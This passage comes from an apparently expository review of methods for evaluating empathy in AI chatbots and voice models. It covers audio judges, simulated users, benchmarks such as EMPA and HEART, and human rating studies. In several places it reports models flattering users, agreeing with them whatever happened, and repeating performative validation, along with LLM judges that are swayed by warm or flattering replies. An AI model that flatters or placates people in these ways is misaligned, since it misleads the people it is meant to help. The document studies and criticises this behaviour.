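The researchers then gave the judge written captions of the audio. Qwen3-Omni's captions were too flattering, describing machine speech as "calm, gentle, and empathetic", and made the problem worse. Captions restricted to objective description brought the judge's scores closer to people's but made them too harsh. A caption can record that a voice is slow, but the judge still has to decide whether it sounds patient or bored.

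### Whether audio judges use the tone

A judge that receives audio can still base its verdict on the words alone. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested for this by keeping the words fixed. They used a speech synthesiser to voice each of 189 sentences in two contrasting emotions, such as anger and sadness. They also wrote two replies to each sentence, one to suit each emotion.

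In the normal setting, the judge receives one recording and picks the better of two replies, so guessing is right half the time. In an easier setting, it receives both recordings and matches each to its reply. The scores below are for prompts that told the judge to pay attention to emotion and tone.

| Judge | One recording | Both recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 65.3% | 91.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 60.1% | 86.0% |
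| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 55.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-Omni | 47.1% | 54.1% |

Gemini-3-Pro could evidently detect the difference in tone, but it often failed to use tone when given only one recording. It scored 55.2% on single recordings without the reminder about tone. Five human annotators scored between 62% and 100% on this task, so some people found it hard too.

Miller and colleagues also tested each step separately, asking the judge to name the emotion and then to choose a reply when the prompt stated the emotion in words. In 26% of the cases where Gemini-3-Pro could do both, it still chose the wrong reply from the audio. GPT-4o more often failed to name the emotion. These failures need different remedies, and a single accuracy figure would not distinguish them. Recordings of real people gave very similar results.

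A second task, which used conversations, was harder still. The user became frustrated at one of two points, and the right reply depended on which of the assistant's failures had caused the frustration. Given one recording, Gemini-3-Pro scored 51.6%, while people scored 88% to 92%.

The gap between the two settings suggests an improvement to AEQ-Bench. Its tone-varied part already has four recordings of each sentence, so a judge could try to match a model's four replies to the recordings. If the replies suit the tones, a good judge should be able to match them correctly.

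Some judges can't recognise emotion well enough to assess empathy in tone of voice. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) reports that when judges had to identify one of eight emotions from sound alone, the best got 68% right and the worst did little better than guessing. Many could also be misled by a wrong reference answer in the prompt. GPT-Audio followed the wrong answer between 45% and 99% of the time, depending on where it appeared.

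Other judges do respond to sound, but to the wrong features. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) changed one property of a recording at a time and asked judges which version had better speech quality. Judges preferred louder clips, as people did. They chose a happy voice over a neutral one 53% of the time, compared with 41% for people. Judges and people both marked down sad voices.

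The study didn't test empathy, and its comparison with human raters used only 60 pairs of clips. But a judge that gives lively voices higher scores could reward a cheerful reply to somebody in mourning. Marking down sad voices is a problem even when human raters do it too, because a subdued voice may be right for that conversation. Raters therefore need to hear what the voice is replying to when they score its delivery.

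The judges rarely mentioned in their written reasons the feature that had changed their verdict. Requiring a judge to quote the conversation helps with text but wouldn't fix this, because a quotation contains only words.

### EmpathyEval, a judge trained for the task

One response to these weaknesses is to train a judge specifically for spoken empathy. *Reflecting Twice before Speaking with Empathy* presents EmpathyEval, which takes a spoken request in Mandarin and the spoken reply. It writes an assessment and gives four scores from 1 to 5, for meeting the person's need, using appropriate wording, understanding the emotion and offering emotional support.

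Its training data comes from 18,000 synthetic dialogues. GPT-4 invented a situation, wrote the request, and wrote replies that were empathetic, neutral or detached. A separate GPT-4 instance scored each reply from the text and emotion labels before a speech synthesiser produced the audio.

Because of this order, GPT-4 could not take account of how the reply sounded. If the synthesiser read a warm sentence flatly, its training score would still be that of a warm reply. EmpathyEval can learn from such data which words and intended emotions deserve a high score, but not much about good and bad delivery.

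EmpathyEval's overall scores correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4's and at 0.71 with the average ratings of three professional annotators on 300 dialogues. Training improved the correlation with human ratings only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.71, but more than halved the average squared error, from 1.83 to 0.81. EmpathyEval was somewhat worse at scoring the understanding of emotion (0.66) than at scoring whether the person's need was met (0.71), which is easier to judge from a transcript.

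### Current voice models

Ayllon and colleagues, who work at the voice AI company Hume, instead collected about 48,000 human ratings of 15 voice systems, including OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. In some scenarios, a user says yes to something while sounding hesitant, afraid or angry, and a good system should notice the mismatch. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 3.76 out of 5 on these scenarios, and GPT-Realtime-2 scored 3.74.

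Ayllon and colleagues tested whether the systems used tone by giving them the same words either as audio or as a transcript. With nine naturalistic scenarios, only four of the 15 systems did better with audio, and ten did worse. With ten scripted scenarios, ten systems did better with audio and five did worse. GPT-Realtime-2 gained 0.17 points from audio in both sets, while the three Gemini systems gained almost nothing in either. The individual results are unreliable because the sets are small and the effect of audio changed direction between them for nine systems. Still, a system that understood tone well should have gained more from audio than these did.

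Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's high score therefore doesn't show that it detected the hesitation. On a related test of responses to emotionally ambiguous speech, a chain of separate programs built around the older GPT-4o scored highest, narrowly ahead of GPT-Realtime-2. Careful wording can apparently make up for much of a system's failure to detect tone.

The same study did not use model judges for these scores because seven recent models' ratings of the expressiveness of synthetic speech had an average correlation of only 0.47 with people's ratings. Without the tests in which the text or instructions revealed the intended emotion, the correlation was 0.25.

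Newer systems have since appeared. *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe* (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026) introduced Google's latest voice models to developers in September. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, from the same month, describes a model that can listen and speak at the same time. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *GPT-Live-1/mini登场* (2026), adds that GPT-Live-1 decides several times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause or interrupt. OpenAI's human tests of the model focused on how pleasant the conversation was and how well it flowed, rather than on empathy.

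This ability also creates new ways to be kind or unkind. A listener can murmur in sympathy while someone is speaking, wait through a long silence, or talk over a person who has begun to cry. AEQ-Bench and EmpathyEval score one finished reply to one finished utterance, so they would not measure any of these behaviors.

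## Empathy over a whole conversation

Suppose the man who lost his job tells a chatbot that he can't face his family, and it replies that this must be terribly hard. He says he has no idea how to tell his wife, and it replies that anyone would feel overwhelmed. He says he has been sitting in his car for an hour, and it replies that his feelings are valid. All three replies could get decent marks on a rubric that scores one reply at a time, such as EPITOME, even though none of them helps him work out how to tell his family.

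To catch this kind of failure, a test needs a user who can react to the chatbot. Stored messages don't work well because, as *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out, a stored "yes" or "how?" can make no sense once the chatbot asks a different question. People can play the user, but they are slow and expensive. Many researchers therefore use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person seeking support.

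### A simulated user with a mood

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) gives each simulated user a mood score from 0 to 100. Each user also has a personality, a detailed story about what has gone wrong, and a hidden intention that it must not state outright. After each reply from the model under test, the simulated user works out the reply's purpose, whether this fits the hidden intention, and how the person would feel. It then moves the mood score by up to 10 points and writes its next message in that mood. It ends the conversation if the score reaches 100 or drops below 10. The model's result is its average final mood score over 100 scenarios.

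In one example, a lonely collector with a mood score of 40 said he went to many events but felt something was missing. GPT-4o briefly suggested that he might be looking for a deeper connection, and his score rose to 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the feeling to a missing link in its own data, and his score fell to 30. OpenAI's o3 listed four kinds of "gap" with exercises for each, and his score rose to 45.

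About half of the simulated users want something emotional, such as praise or a patient listener, and the rest want advice or analysis, so a model can't do well with all of them using one style. Of the 18 models tested, all now old, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o came first with a score of 79.9, while the August 2024 version scored 31.8.

A user's mood can improve even when the support is poor. In 11 of the 100 scenarios, the simulated user wants to hear that they were not at fault, so a model can score well by agreeing, whatever happened. People can miss this kind of agreement too. In *What Users Cannot See*, a majority vote of lay raters caught only 60% of the replies that experts had identified as endorsing the user's view.

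Zhang and colleagues report that the mood scores correlate at 0.82 with Barrett-Lennard's questionnaire about the quality of a relationship. DeepSeek-V3 played the simulated user and also rated that user's inner thoughts against the questionnaire, which no person filled in. The correlation therefore mostly shows that the model's outputs are consistent with each other.

A smaller check with people is better evidence. Four annotators predicted whether the simulated user's mood should rise or fall at 100 points in the conversations. The mood moved in the direction the majority predicted in 90% of cases, while the annotators agreed with each other in 78.5%. The check covers only the direction of the change, and the annotators were guessing how somebody else would feel.

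The scores also depend on which model plays the user. The tested models averaged 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 as the user and 64.8 with GPT-4o, partly because GPT-4o responded well to superficial reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!" The order of the models changed much less, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The rankings are therefore informative, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing which model played the user.

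### How EMPA scores a conversation

A single mood score can't show what kind of help was missing. *EMPA*, which the company Nature Select published in March 2026, divides a person's need into three parts and tracks each one. The test runs as follows:

1. **Persona:** Language models turn real conversations into detailed character cards. One describes Lin Xiaoyue, who is 23 and has quit her job to study for a graduate entrance exam. Her mock exam scores have stopped improving. She wants somebody to understand why she took the risk, has no use for study tips and finds slogans about hard work irritating.
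2. **Starting deficit:** A judge model reads the card and rates three needs. The cognitive need is to be understood, the affective need is to have one's feelings recognised and accepted, and the proactive need is to regain the motivation and confidence to act. Each need is a negative number, and zero means that nothing is lacking.
3. **Conversation:** A simulated user plays the character, with fixed traits and memories, and the model under test replies.
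4. **Judging:** At regular intervals, the judge rates the latest replies on each of the three needs. It scores progress and harm separately and has to quote evidence for both.
5. **Directing:** A director model reads these ratings. It can let the conversation continue, have the simulated user reveal a memory, change the pace or end the conversation.

The score for each turn is:

ΔE = v · v*

Here v is the reply's effect on the three needs, and v* is an arrow of length 1 that points from the person's current deficit towards zero. The dot product multiplies the matching numbers in v and v* and adds the results. A reply scores highest when it helps with the greatest needs.

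Suppose a person's deficit is (−3, −4, 0), meaning they need to be understood, need comfort even more, and have no trouble with motivation. Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing the deficit by 5 and reversing the signs gives v* = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

| Reply | Effect (v) | Score (ΔE) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that makes the problem clearer | (2, 0, 0) | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Comfort | (0, 2, 0) | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
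| Clear advice that blames the person for being upset | (1, −5, 0) | 0.6 − 4 = −3.4 |

The example uses effects of 2 to keep the arithmetic simple. The real scoring key gives 1 point for competent progress and 3 for a reply that changes how the person sees or feels about the problem. It subtracts 2 to 5 points for harm, because one hurtful reply can undo several good ones.

After each rating, the deficit and v* change. If the model chose comfort, the deficit is now (−3, −2, 0) and v* is about (0.83, 0.55, 0). Another equally good comforting reply would score only 1.1, while the advice would now score 1.7. The chatbot that kept telling the man in the car that his feelings were valid would score even lower, because the judge gives no credit for repetition and takes off up to 5 points for repeated stock phrases.

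A conversation counts as a success if its turn scores add up to a high enough total and either the deficit is nearly gone or the model kept working in the right direction. The second option lets a model succeed with people whose troubles no conversation could resolve. A model's final score, EPM-Q, weights outcome at 40%, efficiency at 20% and stability at 40%, and it can exceed 100.

### Reversed needs and flattering replies

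*EMPA* includes two tests of whether the scores respond to the right things. The first reverses some of the persona's needs but leaves the reply unchanged, so a reply that suited the original persona should score lower. In the worked example, swapping the two needs would change v* to (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the same comfort would score 1.2 instead of 1.6.

The score fell in 72.5% of 251 pairs. The average fall was 1.22, from an average starting score of 2.61, but the median fall was only 0.17, so a minority of large drops accounts for most of the average fall. Some of the fall may come from how the researchers picked the replies, all of which had positive scores to begin with. If the judge's ratings are noisy, replies picked this way will tend to score lower the second time even if nothing has changed. Scoring the same replies twice with the same persona would show how much of the fall this explains.

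The second test replaces a reply with performative empathy in the form of emotional platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon. The score fell in 81.6% of 98 pairs, by 4.36 on average, a large drop on this scale. However, the judge's instructions already tell it to mark down performative empathy on all three needs. The test is useful evidence that the judge can recognise performative empathy and follow the instruction, but it doesn't show that people would be put off by the same replies.

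A simpler scorer rated the flattering replies 1.65 higher than the originals on average. This result is hard to interpret because *EMPA* describes the scorer in two ways. In the results table, it is a language model judging directly without a rubric, but in the text, it is a magnitude-only term, meaning the length of v without its direction.

If a direct judge gave the flattery higher marks, the flattery misled it. A higher magnitude-only score is harder to interpret, because it measures only the length of the effect and ignores whether the effect is good or bad. A harmful reply with the effect (−2, −2, −2) has a length of about 3.5, while a helpful one with (1, 1, 0) has a length of about 1.4. The score could therefore go up because the judge rated the flattery more negatively.

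Another scorer used the same rubric with a simple weighted sum instead of the arrows. It detected the flattery in 85.9% of pairs, slightly more often than the full method, so the rubric alone seems enough to detect performative empathy. The arrows helped more when the persona changed, since the weighted sum fell in only 46.2% of those pairs and hardly moved in 44.2%.

### Kind replies without progress

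The leaderboard from March 2026 covers 16 models, of which the table below shows eight. Newer models have since replaced the leaders.

| Model | Outcome | Efficiency | Stability | EPM-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 113 | 121 | 94 | 107.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 104 | 104 | 94 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 102 | 97 | 93 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 102 | 70 | 90 | 90.7 |
| Seed 2.0 | 104 | 60 | 85 | 87.6 |
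| DeepSeek V3 | 94 | 57 | 73 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 23 | 41 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 28 | 21 | 14.3 |

The models in fourth to ninth place mostly succeeded, but slowly. They tended to tell the person again and again that their feelings made sense, without helping them see the problem differently or do anything about it. Seed 2.0, the clearest case, matches Gemini 3 Pro's outcome score, but its efficiency is little more than half as high. It rarely said anything harmful, but it often ran out of turns. *EMPA* attributes this to safety training that makes models avoid risky interventions. That is plausible, but nobody tested it by comparing versions of a model with different training.

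The gaps between models were wider with guarded personas, the half that have a high threshold for empathy and push back against generic comfort. When these personas mainly needed emotional support, Claude 4.6 Opus scored above 105, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro scored above 95, and every other model scored below 90. All the models did worst when a guarded persona needed help to act.

These results partly follow from the design. The simulated users are instructed to reject stock phrases and the judge is instructed to penalise them, so a model that relies on them is bound to fail. The results don't show whether real people in distress would react the same way.

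The ranking also depends heavily on the fixed weights. On outcome alone, the models in second to eighth place are within about five points of each other, and most of the distance between them in the ranking comes from efficiency. That weighting makes sense for the man in the car, who needs to go home at some point, but less so for someone in mourning, who may want to say the same thing several times to an unhurried listener.

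Another flaw in efficiency is that one of its three parts measures how directly the person's state moved from start to finish, regardless of where it ended up. Llama 3.1 8B was the model whose replies tended to make the simulated users feel worse, yet it scored 82.6 on this part, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 81.4, apparently because the users' states worsened fairly directly. This part accounts for more than a third of Llama's total score.

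The leaderboard uses only 30 of more than 1,000 scenarios, ten for each main need, so the two-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro could easily be chance. The gap between either of them and GPT-4o is too large to be easily explained by chance.

Nature Select designed the benchmark, chose the weights and ran the tests. None of its own models are on the leaderboard, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. It has published the code and the character cards, so other researchers can repeat the tests, but developers can also train models on them. The company also presents the scores as a training signal, which would make the test circular.

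The most serious objection is that no person has confirmed the scores. Nature Select ran a pilot in which annotators studied a persona and rated each reply in character. The annotators disagreed so much that the researchers decided not to use their ratings as a standard. One reason was that annotators couldn't imagine themselves as, for example, an elite climber or someone with a rare disease, and fell back on stereotypes.

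That is a fair reason to distrust the pilot, but it is also a reason to distrust the simulated users. If people can't tell how an elite climber would take a reply, a language model probably can't either. The model may give the same stereotyped answer every time, which would look like reliability.

### Models and people in the same conversations

None of these scores show how well a person would have done. *HEART* (2026), from the healthcare company Hippocratic AI and three American universities, compares people with models directly. It takes 300 conversations from ESConv, a collection of emotional support chats between crowd workers, and cuts each off when the person seeking help reveals distress or asks for something. In 20 of them, a language model rewrote that person's messages to be hostile.

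Twelve people, some of them clinicians, wrote the next reply, three for each conversation. The models wrote theirs under the same limit of one to three sentences. Judges then saw two replies side by side without knowing who had written them. The human judges picked the more natural and empathetic reply without a rubric. The LLM judges used a rubric with five criteria, such as whether the reply picks up on specific details.

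When human judges compared a model's reply with a person's, they preferred the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8% of the time, with ties in the rest. Excluding ties, the models won about 57% of the time. In the overall Elo ratings, GPT-5 came first with 1,612. The entry for people, which uses the best of the three human replies to each conversation, scored 1,510. That gap implies that GPT-5's reply would beat the best human reply roughly 64% of the time. Hippocratic AI's own model, Polaris 4.0, came second with 1,604, which is a reason to repeat the study independently.

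LLM judges agreed with people in 78.7% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other (79.5%). When the human judges were divided, agreement fell to 61.3%, and the LLM judges tended to favour warm replies that could have suited any conversation. *EMPA* tries to guard against this same preference for performative empathy.

People also spread their replies more evenly over 15 kinds of support, including offering a different perspective, while the models relied on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. This variety seemed to matter most with hostile seekers. People more often named the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to repeat the reassurance that had worked elsewhere. Models that did better than the human writers in ordinary conversations only matched them with hostile seekers, though 20 conversations are too few for a firm conclusion.

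*HEART* uses whole conversations but tests only the next reply. A crowd worker wrote the earlier replies, and nobody answers the new one. Because the model replies only once, the test can't detect a validation loop, in which a model would reply with "that sounds really hard" at every turn.

This may be why the two benchmarks give such different results for some models. In *HEART*, GPT-4o ranked slightly above both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In *EMPA*, its score was little more than a third of either model's. GPT-4o might write good single replies and then fail to build on them. But the benchmarks also use different judges, people and length limits, so the comparison is only suggestive. The same judges could test the idea by rating GPT-4o's first and tenth replies in the same conversation.

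### How well simulated users stand in for people

Tests of whole conversations, like many safety tests of chatbots, depend on simulated users. Researchers used simulated users for years without checking them much. As late as October 2025, *SimulatorArena* (2025) found no benchmark that systematically tested whether they were good proxies for people.

The largest check of simulated users so far comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) took a test in which a simulated customer tries to change a flight or return a purchase, and had 451 people play the customer instead. They compared 31 simulated users with these people on how they talked, shared information, asked for clarification and reacted to mistakes, as well as on how often the tasks succeeded and how they rated the service. On a combined similarity scale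 from 0 to 100, separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulated user scored 76.0 when compared with people.

The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They gave all their details at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and quietly tried something else when the assistant made a mistake, instead of complaining as people would. They also rated the assistant too highly afterwards. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the assistant seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall quality by 18%.

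Stronger models were not reliably better at imitating people. The four models that developers had trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below most of the general-purpose models in the main results. One limit of the study is that the human participants were also acting, working from a written description of a customer's problem.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison on the retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users made the assistant look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse than it was on hard ones. They were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A benchmark that relies on them may therefore be less accurate about how well a system serves some groups.

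These results may not carry over to emotional support, because a person returning a pair of shoes is not in much distress, but the limited evidence from emotional support agrees with them. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), volunteers with experience of peer support talked to a simulated client in distress. One objected that real people "just blurt things out" instead of speaking in paragraphs, and two others found the client unusually cooperative or emotionally stable. Several still found the client's emotions believable enough to keep talking.

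Heo, Jin and Jo (2026), in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, tried to build a more difficult simulated user. They trained it on 8,868 conversations from Reddit support groups and kept the short, rude and evasive messages that other researchers tend to filter out. Each simulated person has a profile with nine features, including how much they resist advice, how much they reveal and whether they swear. Three graduate students in clinical psychology compared the new simulator's conversations with those of three earlier simulators, and preferred the new one about 70% of the time on how natural, authentic and psychologically plausible the person seemed.

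Heo and colleagues then had seven support models talk to this simulator and to an earlier, more cooperative one. With the more difficult users, the models scored lower on supportive skills and their ranking changed. Two psychology students also rated 60 of the conversations, to check that the LLM judge wasn't just reacting to the users' bad temper. The table shows how much the scores dropped, on a scale from 1 to 5.

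| Skill | Psychology students | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Giving useful information | −1.92 | −1.47 |
| Making suggestions | −1.58 | −1.07 |
| Identifying the problem | −1.17 | −0.73 |
| Comforting | −0.90 | −0.83 |
| Sharing experience | −0.42 | −1.07 |

The students saw an even larger drop than the LLM judge did on four of the five skills. Fluency hardly changed, even though the models helped less. The models kept apologising to users who resisted and kept asking questions of users who said little. These patterns closely resemble the validation loops in *EMPA*, even though a different team built the simulated users from different data.

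The study did not test human supporters, who would presumably also find these people harder to help. The seven models it tested were small, GPT-5-mini and six versions of Llama 3 8B. The drop therefore shows that cooperative users make these models look better than they are, but not that the models are worse than people or that the largest models would struggle as much.

Even this simulator often failed to behave as instructed. Its behaviour matched its profile with an average F1 score of 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.32 for an untrained GPT-5. It kept to the right message length fairly well, but scored only a little above 0.4 on psychological features such as resistance and self-disclosure. A researcher who asks for a resistant user may therefore get one who gives in after two messages, and would then wrongly credit the support model with persuading them.

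*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* recommends validating the simulated user, like any other part of a measuring instrument, before using its conversations to judge a system. For *EMPA*, that would mean recruiting people who have given up a job to study for an exam and having them talk to the same models. Researchers could then check whether the simulated Lin Xiaoyue opens up, loses patience and feels better at the same points as these people do.

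## Observers' ratings and the experience of the person helped

A simulated user can only estimate how a person would take a reply. Researchers can also ask real people, but they often treat ratings from three kinds of rater as interchangeable. Third parties read the transcript and imagine how the reply would feel. Experts read the same transcript and apply a framework such as EPITOME. Recipients rate the reply they got to their own problem.

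A third party, an expert and the person helped can judge the same reply differently. In *SENSE-7*, the study of people's conversations with AI, one participant told a model that they were worried about making progress on several projects. It replied with seven suggestions. The participant wrote that this was a lot and "kind of overwhelming", so the model apologised and offered three simpler ones. A third party might approve of the apology and the shorter list. An expert using EPITOME might give some credit for the apology but none for explorations, because the model asked no questions. The participant rated the reply "Poor", called its empathy superficial, and said that they would have felt invalidated in the same conversation with a person.

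Recipients can also be the most generous of the three. Another participant in the study got a routine warning that some examples were simplified and left out unusual cases. An expert using EPITOME would find nothing in that warning to score, but the participant took it as a sign that the model had considered their request from several perspectives.

Expert ratings have the advantage of applying one standard to everybody, but that standard may not be the recipient's. Kumar and colleagues' experts, for example, barely agreed with recipients.

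### Third parties prefer AI replies

Most headlines about AI being more empathetic than people are based on third-party ratings. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 people. The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts, half about good experiences and half about bad ones, and had GPT-4 write five replies to each.

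In the first two experiments, the human replies came from the five lay writers, out of ten, whom members of the research team had ranked highest for compassion. In the last two, they came from five trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. Participants saw one AI reply and one human reply to each account, rated each for compassion from 1 to 5, and picked the better one.

In the first experiment, no participant knew whether a reply came from an AI or a human. The AI replies averaged 4.08 and the human replies 3.50, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations. In the second and third experiments, half of the participants saw replies labeled as AI or human.

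| Human writers | Labels | AI's lead in compassion (1–5 scale) | AI reply picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected lay writers | Hidden | 0.65 | 68% |
| Selected lay writers | Shown | 0.27 | 57% |
| Crisis responders | Hidden | 0.83 | 74% |
| Crisis responders | Shown | 0.38 | 62% |

Labels cut AI's lead by more than half but did not remove it. In the fourth experiment, where everybody saw the labels, AI still led the crisis responders by 0.50 points on compassion. Its largest lead was on caring, at 1.02 standard deviations. In all four experiments, AI's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

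This is solid evidence about what readers like, but much weaker evidence about crisis responders. Only five took part. They normally help people by telephone, but here each wrote a single reply to an invented account and could not ask questions. They also did no better than the selected lay writers, which suggests that the task made little use of their training.

No participant had lived through the events in the accounts, so nobody could report whether a reply had helped. Ovsyannikova and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to people who receive the replies.

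### Feeling heard by a machine

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, asked recipients themselves whether they felt heard. Participants described a complicated situation in their own lives, and either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote a reply of similar length. The researchers then told participants, sometimes falsely, that the reply came from a person or from AI, so that they could separate the effect of the words from the effect of the label.

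cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean-language course page, reruns the analysis on the study's open data from 455 people. The first two columns of figures below come from that analysis, and the last adds them together.

| Rating (1–7) | Effect of AI's words | Effect of the AI label | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 | −0.11 |
| Accuracy of the reply | +0.69 | −0.32 | +0.37 |
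| "The responder understood me" | +0.72 | −0.70 | +0.02 |
| Connection to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 | −0.29 |

The sum estimates how an AI reply labelled as AI compares with a human reply labelled as human. Adding the effects is reasonable because the AI label lowered ratings of AI and human replies by about the same amount. The margin of error on each sum is roughly 0.4, so none clearly differs from zero. When replies were labelled accurately, the higher ratings for AI's better wording and the lower ratings caused by the AI label roughly cancelled out. In a blind comparison of the same replies, AI would have been rated clearly higher.

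The label lowered ratings of accuracy the least and ratings of connection the most. That makes sense, because recipients can check a summary of their own situation regardless of who wrote it, but connection requires another person.

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of authorship labels on a larger scale, in nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies, but participants were told that either a person or an AI had written them. They rated the replies as more empathetic when they believed a person had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the recipient's emotions and caring about the recipient.

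Participants who suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply also rated it lower, although nobody had suggested this to them. Hiding the label therefore doesn't make a test neutral, because raters still guess whether AI was involved. The psychologist Anat Perry warns in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that messages may no longer seem sincere at all once people assume that AI writes all of them.

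Crediting a person alongside the AI may not raise empathy ratings either. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice 0.27 standard deviations more empathetic when it was labelled as written by a human than when it was labelled as written by AI. They rated advice labelled as the joint work of a human and AI no more empathetic than advice labelled as AI's alone.

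### Which source people choose

Outside experiments, people usually decide whom to turn to before they see any reply. Participants in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) made the same kind of choice. In the first three studies, they imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI" and read a reply that really came from that source. In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives and later received replies to up to two of them.

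| Situations | Human writers | Chose human | AI's lead in ratings (1–7 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined suffering (152 people) | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Imagined suffering (196 students) | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| Imagined good and bad events (195 students) | Selected lay writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| Participants' own situations (148 people) | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 |

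The ratings in the first row combine several judgments of quality, and those in the other rows measure feeling heard. In every study, people chose the human source more often but rated the AI replies higher. The preference for humans was modest, and about a quarter of the participants in the first and fourth studies chose AI most of the time.

AI's lead depended heavily on who wrote the human replies, and ranged from large against research assistants to small against writers whom other researchers had selected for quality. The third study reused replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments, so the results can be roughly compared. In those experiments, third parties who knew the sources rated AI higher by 7% to 13% of the scale's range. When participants in the third study imagined being the recipient and chose the source themselves, the lead was 3% to 4%. The participants and questions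 also differed, so the change of role may not be the only reason for the smaller lead.

The result for people's own situations is less certain than it looks, because each participant chose one problem for AI to answer and a different one for a human, then compared the replies. If participants gave AI the problems that were easier to answer well, its replies would have had an advantage. Having both answer the same problem would remove this doubt.

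Wenger and colleagues conclude that people benefit from AI empathy even though they avoid it. But their participants rated the replies just after reading them, so the ratings show that they liked the replies and felt heard, but don't measure whether they were better off later. AI replies did not reliably outscore high-quality human replies on connection and authenticity. The Jerusalem Post's *Study: Even when responses are identical, people prefer human empathy over AI* reports that participants in Rubin and colleagues' research would wait days for a human reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately.

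### When the AI label helps

An AI label can also make support easier to accept. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026), 600 people took part in a simulation in which a supervisor spoke to them rudely for being late. They described the incident and then all heard the same recorded message of support, which some believed came from a coworker and others believed came from AI.

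People who believed the response came from AI worried less about being judged (3.00 against 3.45 on a scale from 1 to 5) and felt less anxious (3.19 against 3.73). A second study with 1,099 people added a stranger from a support hotline, and people still reported the least worry and distress with the AI label. A third study, in which 448 people discussed real incidents with a person or a chatbot, found the same pattern.

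Every group in the first two studies received support, so the AI label may not have soothed anyone. The human label may instead have made people more anxious, which would fit the researchers' explanation that people fear a human listener's judgment. The incidents were also minor, and the data for those two studies date from 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot.

These findings are compatible with the label penalty because they concern distress rather than perceived empathy. Someone could find a message less caring because a machine wrote it and still feel calmer after hearing it. Measuring only perceived empathy would not capture this calming effect.

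Raveendhran and Foulk also found that expectations affect ratings. In a pilot study, people expected humans' capacity for empathy to be 6.41 out of 7 and AI's to be 2.69. In later experiments, AI exceeded people's expectations by more than human supporters did, which made its support seem more effective. If expectations of AI rise, the same reply could get lower ratings in a few years, so recipients' ratings from different years may not be comparable.

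### Ratings from people's own conversations

Most of these studies involve a single reply, but *SENSE-7* follows 109 employees of a large technology company through 695 conversations over about four weeks. Each used one of four AI systems, built on models that are now old, whenever they wanted help. About 44% of the conversations were about information tasks, 30% about personal issues and 26% about problems at work.

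After each conversation, the participant went back through every reply and rated its empathy from "very poor" to "very good", or marked empathy as irrelevant. They also rated seven aspects of it:

- recognising their feelings
- understanding their point of view
- responding in a suitable way, including knowing when to give advice
- showing concern
- showing interest
- considering their circumstances
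- remembering what they had said before

Participants considered empathy relevant to only 45.9% of the replies. A benchmark that scores every reply for empathy may therefore penalise models for lacking it where users wouldn't expect it.

Conversations that contained a reply rated "poor" or "very poor" got overall empathy ratings 1.14 standard deviations lower than those that didn't. After adjusting for the system, the topic and the participant's characteristics, the difference was 0.66 points on the five-point scale. An average over replies can hide a bad reply. For example, nine replies rated 5 and one rated 1 average 4.6.

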